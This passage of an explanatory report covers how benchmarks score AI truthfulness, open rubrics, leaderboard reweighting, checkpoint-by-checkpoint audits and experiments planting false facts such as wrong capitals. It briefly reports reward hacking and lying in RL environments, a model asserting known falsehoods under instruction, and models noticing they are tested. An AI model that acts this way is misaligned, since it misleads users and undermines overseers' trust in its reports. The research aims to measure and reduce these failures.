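Benchmarks have to change as scores approach the maximum. SimpleQA Verified is a test of memory only, because models with search tools score almost perfectly on it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its main index because scores were already near the maximum. The company also removed questions that had become too easy from AA-Omniscience, which lowered models' scores by 2 points on average, so part of any change in scores between versions comes from the questions. This drop is small compared with the rise in the top score from 4.8 to 67 in about a year.

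### The scoring rules of popular benchmarks

Most benchmarks do not test truthfulness specifically, and these have more influence on which models developers release. Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards as they stood in June 2025 and found ten main evaluations between them. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know":

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice exams with no option to abstain.
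- Omni-MATH, the hardest level of MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR compare the model's answer with a known one.
- IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions, such as avoiding commas.
- SWE-bench tests whether a change to a program solves the reported problem.
- Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions, which it grades as right or wrong. It also reports calibration, but not as its main score.

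WildBench uses real conversations and a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions give 5 or 6 points to a fair answer that may contain factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user solve the problem. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey shows how common such scoring is, but not how much it matters for each benchmark. Running the tests usually reveals a failed attempt on SWE-bench, so a wrong answer to a factual question is more likely to mislead someone.

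Penalizing errors changes the ranking in the SimpleQA table above. Accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, but with one point off for each error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison on the standard version of SimpleQA and again found o4-mini more accurate, by 20.6% to 16.0%.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an "open rubric". For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 1 and an abstention earn 0, with an instruction to answer if more than 50% sure. When wrong answers carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

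GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini when the question included an instruction that only correct answers earned credit. It almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy under ordinary scoring had come from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple consistency check that reduces hallucination. A model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Kalai and colleagues ran this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

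| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question stated no rule, the check reduced GPT-5's share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) from 44% to 14%, but it also lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four models.

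(In the version with a stated rule, the question offered half credit for abstaining. This creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1, and the table converts the scores to that scale.)

The middle column shows that a penalty makes the check worthwhile even if the question does not mention the penalty. Stating the rule in the question also lets the model adapt to it, which alone raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. The same questions can also test a model at several levels of risk. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

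Kalai and colleagues report that their method also improved accuracy by 1 to 2 points when the stated rule had no penalty. In that case, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so this gain came from a different procedure.

The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which version of a system looks better. It involved no model training, and it does not show that developers would respond to the new scores or that their next models would hallucinate less.

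### Objections to open rubrics

Users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. Benchmarks could hide the penalty and vary it by subject, which would test whether a model can judge how serious an error is. But someone would then have to decide how much worse a wrong drug dose is than a wrong film date. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the rule because this avoids that dispute and lets a model distinguish a test from other situations. That is a good argument for stating the rule to compare models fairly, but it does not show that caution learned on tests will carry over to ordinary questions.

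Answers can also be hedged. "I would guess 1874" gives the user more information than "I don't know" and is less misleading than a flat "1874". Kalai and colleagues use only the categories right, wrong and withheld for simplicity, but say that it would be desirable to extend them to cover hedged answers. Sadi and colleagues' results support this, and also suggest adding a category for requests for clarification.

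Accuracy on AA-Omniscience has risen from at most 39% in November 2025 to 79%, but the most accurate model still does not abstain reliably. It gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. OpenAI argues that greater accuracy will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine, so accuracy can never reach 100%. The rise in accuracy makes the opposing view more plausible than it was when OpenAI made this argument.

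Finally, a developer could leave existing benchmarks unchanged and add a separate one for hallucination. OpenAI argues that this would have little effect while hundreds of other evaluations still reward guessing.

### Whether leaderboards have changed

Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its main Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. In version 5, from October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and "non-hallucination" for another 5%. The company also bases 60% of the index on private questions or answers. A model can now improve its headline rank by hallucinating less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations.

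The new weighting discourages weak guesses. If non-hallucination is 1 minus the hallucination rate, replacing an abstention with a guess raises the index on average only when the chance of being right is above

1/(3 − 2c − h),

where c is the model's accuracy and h is its hallucination rate. This is never less than one third, so the 30% guess about our station always loses.

For very accurate models, though, the formula can lower a model's score for learning a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. It scores 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or about 10.04 points, on this part of the index. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it skipped, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its 12 errors are now divided by 20 instead of 21, and its total falls to 10.00. The benchmark's net score avoids this problem by subtracting wrong answers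 from right ones.

Most of the index still rewards completed work. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of programming tasks, makes up 15% of the index and gives no credit to an attempt that fails any essential check. The announcement describes no credit for a model that admits it could not finish.

Other evaluations have adopted parts of the proposal. Artificial Analysis runs a smaller index that uses the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with an added option to decline. Its version of a legal benchmark, made with the company Harvey, gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. AA-Omniscience is close to an open rubric, since models are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better.

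*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes the city of Amsterdam's published comparison of models for government staff, which rates "factuality" and "honesty" separately. Honesty here means admitting when the model cannot answer, which is closer to abstention than to what MASK measures. The researchers added the honesty rating after the city's advisers said that a failure to answer was acceptable if the model was open about its limits. Models that rated high on factuality did not always rate high on honesty, so a single combined score would have hidden the difference.

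Google DeepMind took another approach in November 2026 with Humanity's First Exam, which repeats easy questions and gives credit only if the model is right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored at least 99.3%. This scoring gives much less credit for random guessing. A model that made a fresh guess at a year each time, with a 30% chance of being right, would pass five repeats only about 0.2% of the time. But if it repeated the same guess, it could still pass 30% of the time, while "I don't know" would earn no credit.

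## Checking truthfulness from the base model to release

To find out which stage of training made a model more or less truthful, a developer has to put the same questions to it before and after each stage, using checkpoints (saved copies of the model). A benchmark score for the finished model does not show this. The table sets out a plan for the whole pipeline. Before seeing any results, the developer should decide how large a change to tolerate, based on how much harm errors would do.

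| Stage | What to compare | What should stop or change training |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A random sample of claims from each source with reference works | Many copies of one false claim, with few documents stating the true version |
| Base model | Its answers and confidence with known facts, grouped by how often the data states them | Errors on facts that the data states often, or poor calibration |
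| Fine-tuning | The same questions before and after, plus a control model trained on other examples | Loss of facts the base model knew, or more wrong answers in place of abstentions |
| Reward model | Its scores for true and false answers of similar length and tone | Higher scores for false answers, especially ones that agree with the user |
| Reinforcement learning | Each checkpoint with the starting model, and the reward with an independent audit | A rising reward while audited accuracy falls |
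| Release | The candidate with the current model, on unused questions and on tasks that rely on facts | More wrong answers than the limit allows |
| Use | The same questions over time, plus a checked sample of real conversations | New errors after an update, or old answers after a fact has changed |

### Data and base model

A data audit has to check whole claims, not only names and numbers. Of the 15 answers in which Tian and Rizoiu's models repeated the false claim about arson arrests, only seven gave the original posts' figure of 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other eight. With the misleading wording, the models repeated the claim almost as often when the passages gave the accurate count of 24 (58% of answers) as when they gave 183 (67%). When the passages described criminal charges instead, the models never repeated the claim, whichever number the passages gave.

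Testers usually show a base model a few questions with answers before asking the test questions. They can then record the probability the model assigns to the right answer and to several plausible wrong ones. If the training data gives the opening year of our station hundreds of times and the model still assigns a higher probability to another year, something is probably wrong with the data or the training. An error is much less surprising if the year appears only once.

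Whether the base model writes "I don't know" is a poor test of what it knows. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model on Classical Chinese texts, with no later training. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable, was on average 2.4 times as high for 92 invented historical events as for 92 real ones. On a smaller set, this ratio grew from 1.21 to 1.50 over seven checkpoints, while the share of answers to unfamiliar questions that contained phrases expressing uncertainty stayed at about 2–8%.

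Phrases professing ignorance were more common on familiar questions. In the old texts, a minister often says "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed answer, and the model had learned this convention. The growth over time was measured on only three prompts per group, and perplexity also reflects unusual combinations of words, so the experiment does not show that the model separates truth from falsehood in general. It suggests testing a base model by the probabilities it assigns and leaving tests of abstention until after fine-tuning.

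### Shifts between stages

The best-known evidence that later training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after all the later stages, together called post-training. OpenAI published only these two measurements, so readers cannot tell which later stage caused the change.

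Results from intermediate stages can reveal changes that a comparison of the first and last models would hide, such as DeepSeek-R1's temporary fall on SimpleQA after further fine-tuning. Publishing the checkpoints themselves also lets outsiders investigate questions that the developer did not think of. The Allen Institute for AI has published both the checkpoints and the data for each stage of Olmo 3. Naboulsi's comparison of invented references across stages depended on such access.

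A comparison of two stages still needs a control. Tian and Rizoiu trained one copy of Qwen3.5 9B on text with false capitals and another on the same text with the true ones. The first copy scored 4.4 points lower on MMLU than the original model, but only 0.3 points lower than the second copy. Most of the loss therefore came from the additional training, not the falsehoods.

### Before and during reinforcement learning

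Testing the reward model takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, so a developer should do it first. The test needs pairs of answers, one true and one false, that otherwise look alike. Some pairs should include a user who suggests the false answer, and others should pair a false answer with "I don't know", because average accuracy can hide a bias that appears only in these cases.

The developer can set the limit with the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty β, in which a reward gap of g in favour of the false answer multiplies its odds by exp(g/β). To keep those odds from rising by more than 10%, the gap has to stay below β × ln 1.1, which is about 0.05 points for β = 0.5 and 0.01 for β = 0.1. A weaker penalty therefore requires a more accurate reward model. If the gap exceeds this limit, the developer should repair the reward model or strengthen the penalty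 before training starts.

During reinforcement learning, the developer needs to check truthfulness independently of the reward. This requires a fixed set of questions with reliable answers and, for open-ended tasks, people who check a random sample of the answers the grader accepted. If they check 200 and find 10 wrong, the share of wrong answers among all those accepted is probably between 3% and 9%. A sharp rise in that share is a reason to pause training, even if the reward is still improving.

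Developers should also count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately on the fixed questions, because training with right-or-wrong rewards can raise accuracy while making the model give false answers where it previously abstained.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose two checkpoints each get about 25% of questions wrong. If they answer separate random samples of n questions, the 95% margin on the difference between their error rates is

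1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75/n).

For two rates near 25%, each measured on a separate sample of 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±3.8 percentage points. With 4,326 questions per sample, the size of SimpleQA, it is about ±1.8 points. A rise from 25% to 28% on 1,000 questions could therefore be chance.

Giving both checkpoints the same questions usually reduces the margin, because neither can get an easier set. Questions that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the difference. Only those that one gets right and the other wrong matter. If these make up a share d of the questions, and D is the difference between the error rates, the margin becomes

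1.96 × √((d − D²)/n).

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the later checkpoint gets 65 wrong that the earlier one got right, and 35 right that the earlier one got wrong. Its error rate is 3 points higher, with a margin of about ±2.0, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. If the checkpoints keep disagreeing at this rate, narrowing the margin to ±1 point takes about 3,800 shared questions. Using separate samples would take 14,400 questions for each checkpoint.

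Tian and Rizoiu compared the two copies on the same 14,042 MMLU questions. Their scores differed by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 0.24. If each copy had answered a separate sample of that size, with error rates near 25%, the margin of error would have been nearly twice as wide.

A model may have changed even if the measured difference could be due to chance. With a margin of ±3.8 points, a developer could measure no difference after making the model 3 points worse. A safer rule is to set the largest acceptable increase in errors, say 1 point, and continue only if the measured increase plus the margin is below that limit.

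Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. That chance would be lower for tests that reuse the same questions, because they are not independent, but it still makes sense to confirm an alarm on a second set of questions before abandoning a run.

None of these margins covers differences between training runs. Tian and Rizoiu trained Gemma 2 9B on false capitals, and its accuracy in one test had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across five runs. To find out whether a training method causes falsehood, and not just whether one checkpoint is worse than another, a developer needs to repeat the training, because adding test questions doesn't measure variation between runs.

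### Facts that pass a direct question

In all the tests so far, the model is asked about a fact directly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, published in October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu also tested what happens when a decision depends on the fact. They trained eight models on statements that gave false capitals for several countries, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements per country. They trained matched copies on the true capitals instead.

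The test is a game called Guess the Capital, which proceeds as follows:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one from training.
2. A program asks the model seven true-or-false questions about whether the capital is among four listed cities. The model does not see the whole board.
3. The program picks the city that best matches the answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer cannot change the result.

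The program follows a fixed rule, so its choice depends only on the model's answers. The table gives results for four of the eight models. Each arrow runs from the copy trained on true capitals to the copy trained on false capitals.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Game ends on the false capital | Game ends on the true capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
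| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

When asked directly, all eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases, but false training raised the false capital's share of game choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. The scoring explains part of this contrast. The direct test counts even a slight preference for the false capital over the true one, while the game ends on the false capital only if several answers point to it. But the smallest model showed a gap even on single questions that separated the two capitals. It favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27–29% for the copies trained on true capitals.

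Counting only choices of the false capital would also miss some of the damage. Gemma chose the false capital 10 points more often but the true capital 26 points less often, because the program can arrive at a third city when some answers are based on the true capital and others on the false one.

Direct questions can also miss an effect. In a test with 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so they would have passed a pass-or-fail test on those facts. But the same facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's preference for the true capital had almost disappeared on the facts that passed, where the true capital's lead in average log probability per token had fallen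 from 18.4 to 0.15. A developer who recorded the size of the preference as well as its direction would have seen this.

Correcting the direct answers did not always repair the decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements in place of the true ones, then trained it on the truth. The corrected model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models with the same extra training but no false statements won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, the corrected model won 82.7%. The severe failure comes from three runs of one small model, so it may not be typical, but it is a reason to return to a checkpoint from before the false text if a correction repairs only the direct answers.

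The bushfire models showed a similar problem with numbers. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. As training continued, answers of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but failed checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 because the models still gave numbers that were far too high. Models trained on unrelated text also failed 68 checks, so the false posts account for only some of these errors.

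Release tests should therefore include tasks where the model has to use a fact rather than state it. After asking when our station opened, a tester could ask the model to plan the station's 150th anniversary. A model that answers 1874 to the first question but sets the celebration for 2021 instead of 2024 would pass only the direct test.

### What developers disclose before release

Developers of commercial models usually publish a system card or model card, which describes a model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was lower by a small amount within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent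 Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

Reporting these setbacks is useful, and separating right from wrong answers shows a change that barely appears in the net score. But Anthropic compares finished models, and its results come from the final version unless it notes otherwise, so a reader cannot tell whether the extra guessing began with the example answers, the reward model or reinforcement learning. Anthropic lists public web pages, private datasets and text from other models among its training data, and says it removes duplicates and filters with classifiers. In this account, it does not give the proportions or describe any check of factual claims. The card also has a section on reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments, which is closer to the audit that developers need.

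OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's data and training in three short paragraphs and omits the dataset's size and results for each stage. It does include a useful stopping rule, under which an alignment evaluation can block Astra models from internal use, so testing matters before public release. A developer could apply the same kind of rule to false statements.

OpenAI also warns that scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change. Nineteen days after publishing the card, it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. For both reasons, a developer should rerun the old model whenever it tests a new one, rather than copy the old score from a previous report.

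Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro also omits results from earlier stages of training. It reports a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparisons between releases can still be informative when they include enough measures. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of GPT-5 and earlier models, covers answers to the kind of requests that users make:

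| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows that saying less was not the main reason gpt-5-thinking improved on o3. Brevity may explain more of gpt-5-main's improvement over GPT-4o, since gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims as well. The chart cannot show how much of either improvement came from training and how much from better use of search results.

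### Keeping tests and graders out of training

Test questions have to stay out of every stage of training, including the example answers and the reinforcement learning prompts, because a model can recite answers it was trained on. Reworded copies cause the same problem, so searching for exact matches is not enough. A model with web access could also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's card includes the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam.

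The graders used for training and for the release test should also be separate. If the same grader does both, answers that exploit its mistakes in training will raise the model's score on the release test too. The release grader should use different evidence as well as a different model, since two models that consult the same mistaken web page will make the same error. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, half of the prompts were written by a model it had not used to generate training data. The same arrangement would suit tests of truthfulness.

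Choosing a checkpoint by its test score also biases that score upward, even if the model never trains on the questions. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally truthful and any two differ on 10% of 1,000 questions. The checkpoint with the best score will, on average, score about 1.3 points too high by luck. Developers therefore need one set of questions for choosing a checkpoint and another that they use only at the end.

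Models may also notice that they are being tested. Test questions that resemble ordinary requests make this less likely but do not rule it out. OpenAI checks Astra's written reasoning for thoughts about how it will be graded or monitored. It also cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Chatbots in use

A released chatbot can change without new training when its developer updates its instructions or the pages it finds change. Facts can change too. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026 that shows that corrections reach chatbots unevenly. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims shortly before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months.

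All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair aircraft window corrected themselves after the fact check appeared. With a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model gave correct answers afterwards, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok also withdrew an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor.

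OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used their developer interfaces, which differ from the products most people use. OpenAI added that the reporters had supplied links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them, but by then the site could have retrieved Full Fact's articles. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. The trial is better evidence that a published correction may fix one model and not another.

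The charity Full Fact published its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in October 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated policies as current or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

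A single release test can easily miss such inconsistency. A chatbot that answers a question correctly on 80% of attempts has an 80% chance of passing if the tester asks once, but only a 33% chance of getting all five right in five independent attempts. Repeated tests still need a wide range of questions. Asking 22 questions daily for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot, which is good evidence of how stable its answers to those questions are but little evidence about other subjects.

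The same limit applies to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. With so few claims, one unusually persuasive rumour could noticeably change the rate. Regular tests of this kind are most useful for finding new failures, which a developer can then trace.

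To make that possible, the developer has to record the model version, the instructions and any retrieved pages with each answer. If the chatbot starts dating our station to 1871, the developer can replay the question with the old model and the new pages, then with the new model and the old pages, to help find which change caused the error. If the new model caused it, the developer can restore the old one and repeat the tests from each stage. If a web page caused it, more training may be unnecessary.
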